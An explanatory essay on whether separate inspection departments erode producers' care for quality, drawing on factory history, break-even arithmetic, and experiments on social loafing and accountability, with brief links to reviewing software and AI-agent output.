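# Separate inspection departments and the loss of producer ownership of quality

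## What is the case against separate inspection, and when would it leave quality worse?

A separate inspection department employs full-time inspectors who examine a company's products and do not report to production managers. Frederick Taylor's system of management raised productivity in American factories but, according to ASQ's *The History of Quality*, lowered quality. The factories then set up inspection departments to keep defective goods from reaching customers. Critics have long argued that the departments also did harm, because production workers came to treat quality as the inspectors' job and took less care over their own work. People have since made the same argument about software testers, and the question now arises again for those who review the output of AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a browser).

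Suppose an operator turns steel pins on a lathe. Once an hour, a cart takes a tray of finished pins down the hall to an inspector, who measures them and sorts the good from the bad. The operator is the producer, meaning whoever makes the work that someone later checks. Inspection is examining finished or part-finished work to decide whether it passes. NIST's *inspection* entry, adapted from an international standard, similarly defines it as examining an item to determine whether it conforms to requirements. Everything before the tray changes hands is upstream of the check, and everything after is downstream.

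The first-pass defect rate is the share of pins that are bad when the tray leaves the lathe. The catch rate is the share of those bad pins that the inspector finds. An escape is a bad pin that he misses and that reaches a customer.

"Ownership of quality" is a loose term for four things. An operator who owns the quality of her pins answers for the bad ones, checks them herself, can stop the lathe and fix it, and feels responsible for how they turn out. She may have some of these without the others. For example, she may lose pay for every rejected pin but have no gauge to measure with, or have a gauge but no authority to stop the machine. The case against separate inspection is that changing who checks the pins changes whom managers hold responsible for them, which then changes how much care the operator takes.

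### How the harm is supposed to come about

When managers move the checking of pins from the lathe operator to a separate inspection department, they start holding the inspectors responsible for bad pins that reach customers. Juran (1995), in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States*, wrote that upper managers commonly asked the chief inspector, "Why did you let this get out?" Nobody asks the operator, who has an output target to meet, so she stops measuring her pins. More bad pins reach the inspectors, and more get past them. Customers complain, managers hire more inspectors, and the operator has even less reason to check. *Better Testing, Worse Quality?* (Hendrickson, 2000) described the same loop among software developers. In *Why we Need a Quality Department*, Baudin (2014) objected to the tasks that companies had traditionally given the quality department, "essentially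 relieving production of responsibility for quality."

None of these steps is automatic. Managers can keep questioning the operator after they hire an inspector. Inspection can even make her more careful if she is penalized for the defects he finds. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, part of the telephone manufacturer's quality handbook, had inspectors certify the quantity and quality of product on which the company paid the production side. An operator who earns nothing for a rejected pin has a reason to measure it before the inspector does. Whether inspection makes operators more or less careful therefore depends a good deal on how managers use the inspector's results.

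Ye (2026) models a version of this point formally in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*. An analyst writes a first report, reviewers revise it, and the employer cannot see how hard the analyst worked. Let S be the probability that a correct first report is still correct at the end, and R the probability that review repairs a mistaken one. If hard work raises the chance of a correct first report by Δ, it raises the chance of a correct final report by only Δ(S − R). The final result therefore depends less on the analyst as reviewers get better at repairing mistakes.

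The same reasoning applies to the lathe operator if the inspector never rejects a good pin (S = 1) and catches 80% of the bad ones, all of which the shop then repairs (R = 0.8). If managers judge her only by what reaches customers, her care makes a fifth of the difference to her record that it would make with no inspector. Even an operator who isn't lazy may take less care as a result. Judging her by whether her pins pass inspection restores most of the incentive, because her care then makes a difference of Δ(S + R − 1), or 0.8Δ in this case. Ye proves that, where both measures reward effort, judging by inspection results rewards it at least as strongly as judging by what reaches customers whenever R is one half or more. An employer who can establish the true quality of the original output gets the whole of Δ, but this requires a record of the work before anyone corrected it.

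### The break-even

Suppose the operator does take less care. Customers may still be better off, because the inspector removes most of what she gets wrong. Let p0 be the first-pass defect rate without an inspector, p1 the rate with one, and c the catch rate. Assume that the shop reworks every pin the inspector rejects and that the reworked pins are good. Without an inspector, the share of pins that escape is p0. With one, it is p1(1 − c). Inspection leaves customers worse off only if

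p1 / p0 > 1 / (1 − c).

For separate inspection to leave quality worse, the operator's defect rate would have to rise more than fivefold if inspectors catch 80% of defects, or more than double if they catch 50%.

The threshold is lower when managers strengthen an existing check than when they add a new one. If the catch rate rises from c0 to c1, and p0 now stands for the defect rate under the old check, the threshold becomes (1 − c0)/(1 − c1). For a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 that is 2.5, so a producer who relaxes enough to make two and a half times as many defects cancels the gain.

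Inspectors' detection rates vary widely. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective items, against an industry average that See puts at 80%. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives 20% to 30% as the usual error rate for complex inspection tasks. It also cites studies of a test that uses a penetrating liquid to reveal surface cracks, in which inspectors detected around 50%. In the experiment reported in *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity–compliant goods*, biosecurity inspectors missed 42.1% of the marked models they were looking for, and their miss rate did not improve over five rounds. The break-even increase in defects is nearly sevenfold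 for the weapons inspectors but about 2.4-fold for the biosecurity inspectors, so the same loss of care among producers could be tolerable in one trade and harmful in another.

Western Electric describes a process that could run at 2% defective but runs at 12%, a sixfold rise, through carelessness or inattention. It gives this only as an illustration and doesn't blame the inspectors, but the figures can be used in the formula. If an inspector caught 80% of the defects, escapes would be 2.4%, worse than the 2% a careful operator would have shipped with no inspector. If the inspector caught 85%, escapes would be 1.8%.

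A less extreme decline is probably more instructive. Suppose the first-pass defect rate rises from 2% to 6% when the inspector arrives, and the inspector catches 80% of defects.

| | First-pass defect rate | Caught and reworked | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 2% | none | 2% |
| Inspector, operator as careful as before | 2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Inspector, operator less careful | 6% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

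Customers see an improvement, since escapes have fallen from 2% to 1.2%. A manager who reads only the complaints will conclude that the inspector was a good hire, which is right as far as customers are concerned. But the operator's loss of care shows up only in the number of bad pins made, which has tripled, and in rework, which 4.8 of every 100 pins now need.

That cost can be large. In a 1994 IndustryWeek interview, *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on the Cost of Quality and the Hidden Factory*, the quality specialist estimated that many American companies tied up 20% to 40% of their capacity in what he called the hidden factory, the part of the organization that exists to do bad work. This was his estimate from experience, and he attributed the waste to processes that drive people into bad work, so it doesn't measure carelessness. Wrongly rejected parts are a further cost, which the formula leaves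 out. The inspectors in See's experiment rejected 35% of the acceptable parts, which she considered unusually high.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming told managers to "cease dependence on inspection" (Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, quotes the full text), but he also had his own break-even rule, which Baudin (2017) sets out. The rule is to inspect every piece if the fraction defective is above the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and to inspect none if it is below. This takes the defect rate as given. Suppose it costs $1 to inspect a pin and $100 when a bad one reaches a customer, which puts the break-even at 1%, and suppose inspection catches 80% of bad pins. At a defect rate of 2% the rule recommends inspection, and this is right if the operator stays equally careful, because inspection and escaped defects cost $140 per 100 pins,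 compared with $200 for escaped defects without inspection. But if inspection causes the defect rate to rise to 6%, the total is $220, excluding rework. Inspection can therefore lose money even while fewer bad pins reach customers, in this case 1.2 per 100 instead of 2.

### When the inspectors cannot keep up

So far the catch rate has been assumed to stay at 0.8 while the number of bad pins tripled, which is generous to the inspector. He has to set each bad pin aside, record it and measure it again after rework, which can leave him less time to inspect other pins.

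Inspectors miss more when they are rushed. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which high time pressure made responses faster but detection worse. The literature review in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* finds the same tradeoff across many kinds of search task. See and colleagues say long shifts also cause poorer inspection, and Western Electric had already noted "inspection fatigue" among people who examined every piece.

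In the worked example, a small drop in the catch rate is enough to reverse the result. With a first-pass defect rate of 6%, escapes return to the original 2% when the catch rate falls to two thirds (in general, to 1 − p0/p1). At a catch rate of 0.6, escapes are 2.4%, and customers are worse off than they were with no inspector. A fixed limit on the inspector's time has a similar effect. If he can deal with at most 4.8 bad pins in every 100, each additional one reaches the customer, and escapes pass 2% once the operator's defect rate exceeds 6.8%. With a constant catch rate of 0.8, they would not pass 2% until the defect rate exceeded 10%. Hiring a second inspector brings the catch rate back up, but it does not lower the defect rate and, if the critics are right, raises it further.

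Software reviewers now describe overload of this kind. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The developers reported that AI-assisted coding brings more and larger pull requests (code changes submitted for review before merging), often from authors who have not looked after their own work, and that tired reviewers then review superficially or skip the review. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) treats reviewers' time and expertise as a finite shared resource that unverified submissions use up. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' online discussions, has a corresponding idea of a limited "review budget". These papers offer testimony and argument about a falling catch rate, but none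 of them measures it.

An inspector may do somewhat better as bad pins become more common, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets fell from half of all items to one in a hundred. A rise in bad pins from 2% to 6% covers only a small part of that range, so the improvement is probably modest.

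The other is sampling, and it matters more. By Western Electric's figures, an inspector who samples 100 pieces from a large lot and passes the lot if no more than five are defective will, in the long run, accept about 80% of lots that are 4% defective and about 20% of lots that are 8% defective. If the shop then sorts the rejected lots perfectly, which is optimistic, the defective pieces that escape make up about 3.2% of output in the first case and 1.6% in the second. Worse work therefore leads to fewer escapes, and production has to do the sorting. The handbook recommended that operators do any unavoidable sorting and inspectors only take samples, because this made production responsible for quality. It also held that companies could reduce inspection but never eliminate it, since someone outside production has to represent the user. The case against separate inspection is therefore strongest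 where inspectors sort every piece for the producer.

### What evidence would count

The claim depends on p1 and p0, and the records that companies usually keep contain neither. Complaints reflect escaped defects, which can fall while care declines, as in the example. Inspectors' tallies reflect p1 multiplied by c, and Hendrickson warned that a growing count may mean better testers or worse work. A tally of 4.8 bad pins per 100 could come from a defect rate of 6% and a catch rate of 0.8, with 1.2% escaping, or from a defect rate of 9.6% and a catch rate of 0.5, with 4.8% escaping.

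Comparing factories with and without inspection departments also cannot establish that inspection makes producers less careful. According to ASQ, managers created the departments because quality had already fallen, so poor work and many inspectors would appear together even if inspectors had no effect on how carefully people worked. The same management system had also changed the producers' jobs and put a new emphasis on output, and those changes could explain the poor work too.

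Testing whether a later check makes a producer less careful would require comparing her own defect rate, measured as the work leaves her hands, with and without the check. The task, tools, pay and time should be the same, and the people should be the same or assigned at random. Her effort would also be a useful measure, such as how long she spends on each pin or how many she measures. The comparison should also hold fixed whom the managers blame for escaped defects, since a shift in blame could itself reduce her care. The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. If a later check raised the producer's defect rate by a third, for example, an inspector who caught 80% of defects would still cut escaped defects by nearly three quarters compared with no inspection.

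## How did factories split inspection from production, and did workers hand over responsibility?

A craftsman who sold his own work held all four parts of ownership: he answered for the work, checked it, could redo it, and had good reason to care how it turned out. In colonial America, as Juran describes it, a master taught his apprentices how to make the product and inspected the goods before he sold them. Most buyers were local, which gave him a large personal stake in satisfying them. Factories separated the four parts gradually, over about a century, starting with checking.

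### Inspectors under the foremen

Early factories divided the old trades into narrow tasks, and many craftsmen became factory workers. Large production departments hired full-time inspectors who reported to the production supervisors, so the same manager controlled both production and inspection.

The Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, a government factory that made small arms for the US Army from the 1790s until 1968, left unusually detailed records of its gauging and inspection. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Raber, Malone and colleagues, 1989) reports that by 1835 the armory had enough gauges for every worker who brought a part to a specified size to have his own. Inspectors appear in its work returns as early as 1830. They worked in the shops under the foremen and accepted or rejected pieces before these left the floor. Inspectors did 9% of the labor that went into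 a rifle in 1878 and 7% in 1898.

Workers at Springfield therefore had inspectors checking their work for decades before Taylor's methods spread, and they still answered for bad work. The armory introduced piece rates in 1806, and by 1819 it paid all but 52 of its 244 workmen by the piece. It kept accounts partly to hold individual workers accountable for unnecessary loss or waste (Tyson, 1990, *Accounting for labor in the early 19th century*). When an inspector rejected a piece, the armory debited the man who had made it. In Ye's model, judging workers by inspection results in this way preserves most of their incentive to be careful.

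It also gave them a reason to hide their failures. Raber and colleagues note that when inspectors and pieceworkers shared a shop, inspectors might favor their friends, workers might conceal failed parts, and foremen might pressure inspectors, whose rejections reflected on how well the shop was run. The historians could not establish how serious these problems became, but the army's managers worried about them. In 1841 a board of inspection noted that irregularities were most likely in the shops farthest from the superintendent. It proposed replacing the four inspectors there with one better-paid inspector who would answer directly to the superintendent. The armory probably ignored the advice.

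Inspectors became independent of the foremen only between 1906 and 1908, when they formed a separate unit under a chief inspector. They worked in separate rooms, and the armory barred them from contact with workers on the shop floor. By 1911, workers had to turn in all their pieces at the end of each day, finished or not, so that they could not secretly dispose of spoiled ones.

Springfield's managers wanted separate inspectors because they distrusted the shops. Their worry about spoiled pieces complicates the claim that inspection makes workers indifferent, since a worker who hides a bad part cares about what the inspector will find. He may take more care to avoid the debit, or take the same care and get better at hiding bad parts, and the number of rejects falls in both cases.

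### Taylor's inspector

In 1882 and 1883, while Taylor was foreman of the machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, he began to break up the job of the ordinary shop boss. His complete scheme replaced that boss with eight specialists, whom he called functional foremen. He introduced five of them at Midvale, including an inspector, whom he ordered to deal with the men directly and not through their gang boss.

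*Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911) makes the inspector "responsible for the quality of the work", but the same sentence requires the workmen, and the "speed boss" who directs how fast they cut, to finish everything to the inspector's satisfaction. The inspector also took the duty over from the ordinary gang boss, not from the machinist. Before the change, by Taylor's account, that boss had to ensure that each man's work was of proper quality, along with eight other duties that few people could combine. The arrangement only partly resembles the transfer of responsibility that critics of separate inspection describe.

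Taylor's inspector also taught. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, he makes sure the workman understands the drawing, then shows him where the work must be fine and exact and where it can be rough and quick. He was one of the four functional foremen who spent their time in the shop helping the men. For large shops, Taylor proposed a chief inspector to train the other inspectors, keep them firm when workmen resisted, and settle disputes with the other bosses. Even with a chief inspector, this arrangement was very different from Springfield's, where inspectors worked in separate rooms. A central department whose main work was sorting good products from bad came later.

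Taylor knew that his system put quality at risk. He told managers to bring in the inspector before the other functional foremen, and to have the whole inspection system running smoothly before they encouraged the men to produce more. Otherwise, he warned, quality would probably fall as quantity rose.

Other parts of the system probably did more to take control of quality away from workers. Taylor wanted "all possible brain work" moved from the shop to a planning department. A written card told the machinist where to start each cut, how deep to make it, what speed and feed to use, and how long he had. A machinist who thought a slower cut would leave a better surface was not free to make one. The system also let companies use lower-paid men. Under Taylor's bonus scheme at Bethlehem Steel, about 95% of the men running roughing machines and about 25% of those running finishing machines had started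 as laborers. Taylor saw this as a benefit because it gave laborers better work and higher pay. It also meant that many machine operators had never learned to judge their own work as a craftsman would.

### Inspecting the inspectors

Taylor's main example of inspection work in *The Principles of Scientific Management* concerns whether inspectors stay careful when someone else rechecks their work. At the largest bicycle-ball factory in the United States, about 120 young women examined polished steel balls for dents, scratches, soft spots and fire cracks. Each woman rolled a row of balls on the back of her left hand under a strong light and picked out the defective ones with a magnet. Most defects were invisible to an untrained eye.

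Taylor wanted the women who inspected the balls to work faster, but expected them to miss more defects if he paid them only by quantity. He therefore began with what he called over-inspection. Each day, four of the most trusted women re-examined lots that the regular inspectors had finished the day before. The foreman changed the lot numbers so the four did not know whose work they were checking. The next day, the chief inspector re-examined one of their lots. Every two or three days, the foreman also prepared a lot with a known number of defective balls of each kind, which neither the inspectors nor the over-inspectors could tell from ordinary work.

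The factory tied pay to output only after that. An inspector earned more for examining more balls, and more still for accuracy, which the factory measured from the over-inspected lots. By Taylor's account, 35 women ended up doing the work of 120, and their accuracy was two-thirds higher than before.

If he is right, the first checker can work more carefully even when a second check is added, provided that her mistakes reduce her own pay. The case can't show more than that, because Taylor changed so much else. He cut the working day from ten and a half hours to eight and a half, added four rest breaks, and seated the women too far apart to talk easily. He also laid off those whose perception was slow, including some of the hardest working and most trustworthy, and he thought this selection contributed more than all the other changes.

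Because the foreman knew how many bad balls he had put into a prepared lot, he could work out each inspector's catch rate, which is impossible from a count of rejects alone.

### The central department

Taylor's precaution evidently failed, or factories did not take it, since quality fell and managers set up central inspection departments. According to Juran's history, managers moved the inspectors from the production departments to a new department under a chief inspector, which the production supervisors bitterly opposed. The new departments usually sampled raw materials and part-finished goods, and inspected every finished item.

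When a defective product got past inspection, upper managers took it up with the chief inspector. Juran writes that they less often asked the production manager, "Why did you make it this way?" In time, people came to believe that the inspection department was responsible for quality.

In the late 1920s, Western Electric's Hawthorne Works was virtually the only factory in the Bell telephone system. At its peak, in about 1928, it employed more than 40,000 people, and 5,200 of them, or about one in eight, worked in the quality department. Production departments gave priority to meeting schedules, achieving high productivity and keeping up piecework earnings, and left quality to the inspectors.

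Hawthorne also had problems that operators could not have fixed by taking more care. Each production department housed a single kind of machine, which led to long production times, huge stocks of part-finished work, gridlocked transport and chaotic paperwork. The planners did not know how to measure the variation in a process. Most measuring instruments showed only whether a part passed or failed, which was enough for sorting but gave an operator little idea of how far her machine had drifted.

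During the Second World War, the US government bought weapons much as it had before, by awarding contracts to low bidders and inspecting what they delivered, often unit by unit. The volume of war production meant that inspection forces again had to grow, this time hugely, and recruiting, training and keeping inspectors became serious problems. The armed forces turned to statistical sampling to reduce the load. They gave their coveted award for contractors, the Army-Navy "E", for meeting delivery schedules.

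Juran attributes the postwar decline in the quality of civilian goods mostly to market conditions rather than to inspectors. Years of shortage had left customers willing to take whatever they could get, established manufacturers put volume first to gain market share, and inexperienced competitors entered the market. Merchants avoided complaining for fear that suppliers would cut their allocations. When supply caught up and complaints grew, companies responded partly by raising the rank of the quality department, whose head now typically reported to the vice president for manufacture.

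Juran writes that by mid-century each department did its part of the work and threw the result "over the wall" to the next, and the quality department sorted the output at the end. Companies trained only the quality department in managing for quality. He considers this a poor system by later standards, but says it was no handicap while competitors worked the same way, and that many American goods earned a good reputation under it.

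In 1944 the Springfield armory moved some of the checking back toward the machines. It created an inspection division within manufacturing, separate from the division that made the final inspection, and transferred many inspectors to it. According to Raber and colleagues, these inspectors checked work at the machine instead of waiting until a part had gone through several operations, and operators gauged their own work as well. By 1945, graphs at individual machines charted quality every half hour, so an operator could see when to sharpen a tool or adjust a setting before her parts went out of tolerance. The armory also added many gauges at the same time, so it's unclear what the operators' own checking contributed.

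### Whom did managers hold responsible?

The claim that workers handed over responsibility rests largely on the writings of Juran and Deming. Both knew American industry well, but neither measured whether workers became less careful after a company set up an inspection department.

Deming's best-known line on the subject, from his book *Out of the Crisis*, is "Divided responsibility means that nobody is responsible" (as quoted in Goodreads' *Out of the Crisis Quotes*). Baudin explains that Deming was objecting to the dilution of responsibility when a product passes through several inspections, although people often apply the line to the worker and the inspector. IndustryWeek's *Quality Words from Dr. Deming*, a podcast on Deming's principles, similarly explains that each inspector believes the other has caught the defects or will catch them.

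Two inspectors who examine the same part are doing the same job, so either can save effort by relying on the other. An operator can leave the measuring to an inspector, but she still has to make the part, and she may have to rework it or lose the pay if it fails. Applying Deming's sentence to her therefore requires a further assumption about how a rejected part affects her.

Elsewhere in the same book, Deming came closer to the usual claim. He wrote that quality control departments had taken the job of quality away from the people who could contribute most to it: management, supervisors, managers of purchasing, and production workers. Production workers come last in his list, and the other three groups are all managers.

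Deming had made a similar complaint in *Report to Management*, a 1972 journal article drawn from his advice to a large company. He wrote that managers too often think they have solved their quality problems by establishing a quality control department "and forgetting about it". He granted that this was in a sense good administration, since it delegates a job and holds someone responsible for it. In his view, it failed mainly because most quality control departments worked within a narrow range of knowledge and their managers could not tell the difference. This argument is about competence, and it could hold even if workers were as careful as ever.

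Juran and Deming also seem to disagree about whom managers blamed. In Juran's history, managers questioned the chief inspector. In Deming's report, their natural reaction to trouble on the production line was to blame the operators. Quality Magazine, a trade publication, describes a manager who does both, blaming the workers for poor quality and demanding to know how a defect got out.

These accounts most likely differ because managers were asking about different events. When a customer complained, they asked why the inspectors had missed the defect. When the shop produced too much scrap, they went to the operators. If so, workers lost responsibility for defects that reached customers but kept at least some of it for work the inspectors rejected, as pieceworkers at Springfield did when the armory debited them. An operator in that position still has a reason to take care, but it is to satisfy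 the inspector rather than the customer, so she will pay less attention to anything the inspector does not check. Juran's belief that quality "belonged" to the inspection department could therefore have spread widely without much change in the defects that inspectors counted.

### Other reasons for careless work

People who worked on the shop floor could see how machinists behaved when no manager was looking, so their studies ought to help. The best known are by the sociologists Donald Roy and Michael Burawoy. Roy studied a machine shop that paid by the piece and published his results from 1952 onward. His first article appears in French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*. Burawoy later worked in the same factory, and in *Manufacturing Consent* he compared his experience with what Roy had found thirty years earlier.

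Roy found that the machinists held back their output day after day. Loafing was more complicated than other researchers had supposed, because the machinists did it in several ways. One was keeping to a "bogey", a level of production that the group treated as its ceiling. The machinists were clearly regulating their effort in response to piece rates and to each other.

That evidence is about the pace of work and bears only indirectly on care. A machinist who stops at the group's ceiling might use the spare time to measure his parts or to talk. To test the claim about inspection, a study would have to record how many of his parts were bad and whether he checked fewer of them when an inspector was due. Roy's work does establish that machinists had strong reasons of their own for working as they did, so an observer who saw one neglecting his parts could not assume that the inspection department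 was the cause.

Piece rates are the most obvious alternative explanation. If a machinist is paid per part and an inspector catches only some of the bad ones, the machinist can earn more by hurrying, even without believing that quality is someone else's job. Taylor made the same point when he insisted on checks before incentives. Delivery schedules have a similar effect on supervisors. A foreman responsible for shipping on time has a reason to keep a worn machine running, and Juran thought the habit of putting schedules first outlasted the shortages that had caused it.

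The original decline began before the central inspection departments existed, so they cannot have caused it, which supports these explanations. The departments may still have prolonged the problem by letting production managers keep pursuing output while someone else dealt with the consequences, but the history would look much the same whether or not they did.

Springfield's historians report that by 1944, nearly round-the-clock production was wearing out machines, fixtures and gauges, and the armory had hired many people unfamiliar with weapons work to replace skilled employees who had left for the armed forces. Operators were working faster, and inspectors were under pressure to keep rejections low. Inexperience and worn equipment could therefore explain an increase in bad parts there, even if workers still cared about quality.

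Even the number of bad parts is hard to establish. Some critical components of the Springfield armory's M1 rifle averaged more than 50% defective against the tolerances on the drawings, yet 98% passed the final functional test. The tolerances were tighter than the rifle needed, and inspectors had been using their judgment about which parts to accept. The armory was embarrassed to find that it rejected very few machine-gun barrels while the Frigidaire Company, which made the same kind, rejected about 13%. The difference arose because Springfield's inspection was less strict, not because its barrels were better. Comparing a factory's reject rates before and after it created an inspection department presents the same difficulty, because a new chief inspector is likely to change the standard as well as the workers' behavior.

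### How much could a careful worker change?

Deming thought that most defects were beyond the worker's control. He distinguished local, special causes, which an operator can often correct, from common causes, which affect every worker in a section equally and which only management can remove. Poor material, a badly maintained machine or a specification that the process cannot meet would be common causes. In a passage of *Out of the Crisis* that the Deming Institute reproduces, he estimated from experience that about 94% of troubles and possibilities for improvement belonged to the system and 6% were special.

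Deming did not want managers to demand perfect work from operators. In a 1972 report, he wrote that asking a worker to produce no defective items makes him responsible for the machinery and for material from earlier operations. Deming thought it fairer to hold the worker responsible for keeping his own process statistically stable, after teaching him to plot charts that show when to adjust it and when to leave it alone. He argued that without those charts, a conscientious worker who tries to improve will make the product more variable.

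Taken literally, his estimate would largely rule out the claim that inspection departments ruined quality by making workers careless. The American factories he knew commonly had such departments, so the estimate describes defects that occurred with inspectors in place. If operators could control the causes of only 6% of those defects, restoring their care completely could remove at most 6%. In the break-even formula, p1/p0 could then be no higher than 1/0.94, or about 1.06. Any inspector who caught more than 6% of the defects would have left customers better off, and even poor inspectors catch far more than that.

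This calculation has two problems. Deming's figure was a rough estimate of where improvement was possible, not a count of defects. More seriously, he classed a cause as common if it affected everyone in a section equally. Suppose a company sets up an inspection department and every operator then measures half as many parts as before. No operator stands out, so a statistician looking at the charts would see a stable process with a high defect rate and attribute the defects to the system. The 94% could therefore include the loss of care that the critics have in mind. Deming would probably have accepted this and added that managers were responsible because they had designed the arrangement.

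He also thought that bad systems make people careless. He quoted the statistician Lloyd Nelson on a worker who knows that the item will be defective however carefully she works: "If no one cares, why should she?" Nelson wrote that when defects are rare, or when someone explains them, she sees that management is doing its part and feels obliged to do hers, because her efforts now make a difference. On this account, a worker may lose interest in quality for reasons unrelated to the inspectors, and removing them would not restore her interest if the material were still bad.

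If most defects did come from the system, it mattered more whether managers had handed over responsibility than whether operators had, and the testimony about managers is stronger. Juran says upper managers were detached from quality because they believed they had delegated it to the quality managers. Companies had no organized way of improving their processes to reduce defects, and responsibility for prevention was vague. Deming's list of the people who had lost the job of quality begins with management. In one of the fourteen points that summarize his advice, as the Institute for Manufacturing at Cambridge prints them, he says supervisors' responsibility must change "from sheer numbers to quality". An operator who noticed that her lathe was wearing out could do little about it if her supervisor answered only for the number of pins, and the chief inspector, who answered for the bad ones,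 had no control over the lathe.

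## Do people take less care when they know someone will check after them?

We cannot tell from factory records whether inspectors made operators careless, because piece rates, worn machines and shifting standards also affected the figures. In a laboratory, experimenters can give the same task to people who work alone and people who expect someone to check their work, then compare their effort. Research on social loafing suggests that an operator will try less hard because someone else shares the job, but research on accountability suggests that she may try harder because someone will look at her work.

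### Why people ease off

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. The first evidence came from rope pulling. According to *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), Ringelmann reported in 1913 that pairs pulled 7% less than expected from their members' abilities, groups of three 15% less, and groups of eight up to 51% less.

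Some of that loss could come from poor coordination, since people in a group may not all pull at the same moment. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* describes how Ingham and colleagues separated the effects of coordination and motivation in 1974. They blindfolded participants and had each pull alone while believing that others were pulling too. People still pulled less hard when they thought they were in groups of two and three, so at least part of the loss came from reduced motivation.

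Later experiments found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their work duplicates someone else's, and when their partner is good at the task. Once their own contribution is identifiable, they work about as hard as they do alone. If they expect their partner to do badly and they care about the result, they may work harder than usual to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, attributed lost effort to low motivation, which arises when people see no value in contributing, see no link between their contribution and a good outcome, or find the drawbacks of contributing too great.

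These conditions apply unevenly to the lathe operator. The inspector can trace bad pins to her only if her tray is kept apart from the others, not tipped with them into one bin. The inspector's work duplicates only her measuring, and a good inspector is a capable partner. Loafing theory therefore predicts that she will cut back on measuring before she gets careless at the lathe, and will cut back most where the inspector is good.

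Loafing matters to engineers because they often add a second person on the assumption that the two work independently. If one inspector catches 70% of defects, two independent ones should catch 91%. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, used an economic model to argue that adding people can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. For two inspectors to do no better than one working alone, though, the loss of effort would have to be large enough to cut each one's catch rate from 70% to about 45%.

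### Why people try harder

In this research, accountability means expecting to justify one's views or decisions to someone else. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many studies to examine when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse, and found cases of each.

Accountability works best under rather narrow conditions. Tetlock found that people think in more complex ways, and often criticize their own reasoning in advance, if they learn before seeing the evidence that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose opinions they don't know. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, he added that they must respect the audience and not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

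Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability helped and others in which it hurt. Accountable people have given better calibrated probability estimates and paid more attention to evidence against their own hypotheses. They have also become more defensive, stuck with failing commitments, and let uninformative details distract them. Schwarz (2007) suggests that the results are mixed partly because extra effort only helps people who already have a suitable strategy for the task. Worrying about the inspector may not help an operator make better pins if she has no gauge or doesn't know how to tell when her lathe is drifting.

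Factory inspection only partly meets Tetlock's conditions. The operator knows about the check before she starts, which should help. But she knows exactly what the inspector will measure, so she can satisfy him without thinking about anything else a customer might need. Once she has made a bad pin, she has a reason to defend or hide it, as the army suspected pieceworkers at Springfield of doing.

It may also matter whether managers judge a worker by her results or by how she works. Tetlock and Mellers set out the arguments over both approaches. Judging people by results can punish them for things they don't control and tempt them to manipulate the score. They give the example of division managers at H. J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose and shifted the timing of shipments to make sure they did. Judging people by process avoids this but can become an empty routine. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy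 and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, described earlier research on which approach motivates people better as scant and inconclusive.

Much of this work concerns opinions, forecasts and ratings, which are quite unlike factory work. An error-checking experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, is closer. They found that accountability made people more accurate and willing to spend longer on the task, and that a backup could "enhance or obscure accountability", depending on its status.

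### Searching for rare targets in pairs

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments on sequential redundancy, in which two people check the same items one after the other. Hospitals use it when two radiologists read the same mammogram.

Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise and easily confused with F. Only one image in ten contained an E. Each image stayed blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of the image each person had looked at and for how long. The frame around the images changed color when someone was taking too long, but participants could carry on searching.

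In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed that they were the first or second member of a pair. Cymek told the 40 that neither partner would see the other's findings and that only the pair's combined result would count. First and second inspectors covered about as much of each image as people working alone, spent about as long on it and found at least as many targets. Cymek had expected both partners to loaf, because the setup hid each person's contribution and made it a duplicate of the partner's. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors into pairs, the pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6.

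The second experiment, with 57 people, differed only in that the second inspector saw the first inspector's marks. The marks actually came from a script that flagged every target in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter. Cymek wanted to build second inspectors' trust in a very good partner and then see whether they noticed when that partner failed.

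First inspectors spent 8.89 seconds on each image, people working alone spent 7.62 seconds, and second inspectors spent 7.02 seconds. First inspectors took significantly longer than second inspectors, but neither group differed significantly from people working alone. Loafing means doing less than one would alone, so second inspectors were not clearly loafing. They spent 8% less time than people working alone, while first inspectors spent 17% more. First inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks, and accountability research would predict extra effort from them, although chance could explain the 17% difference (p = 0.072).

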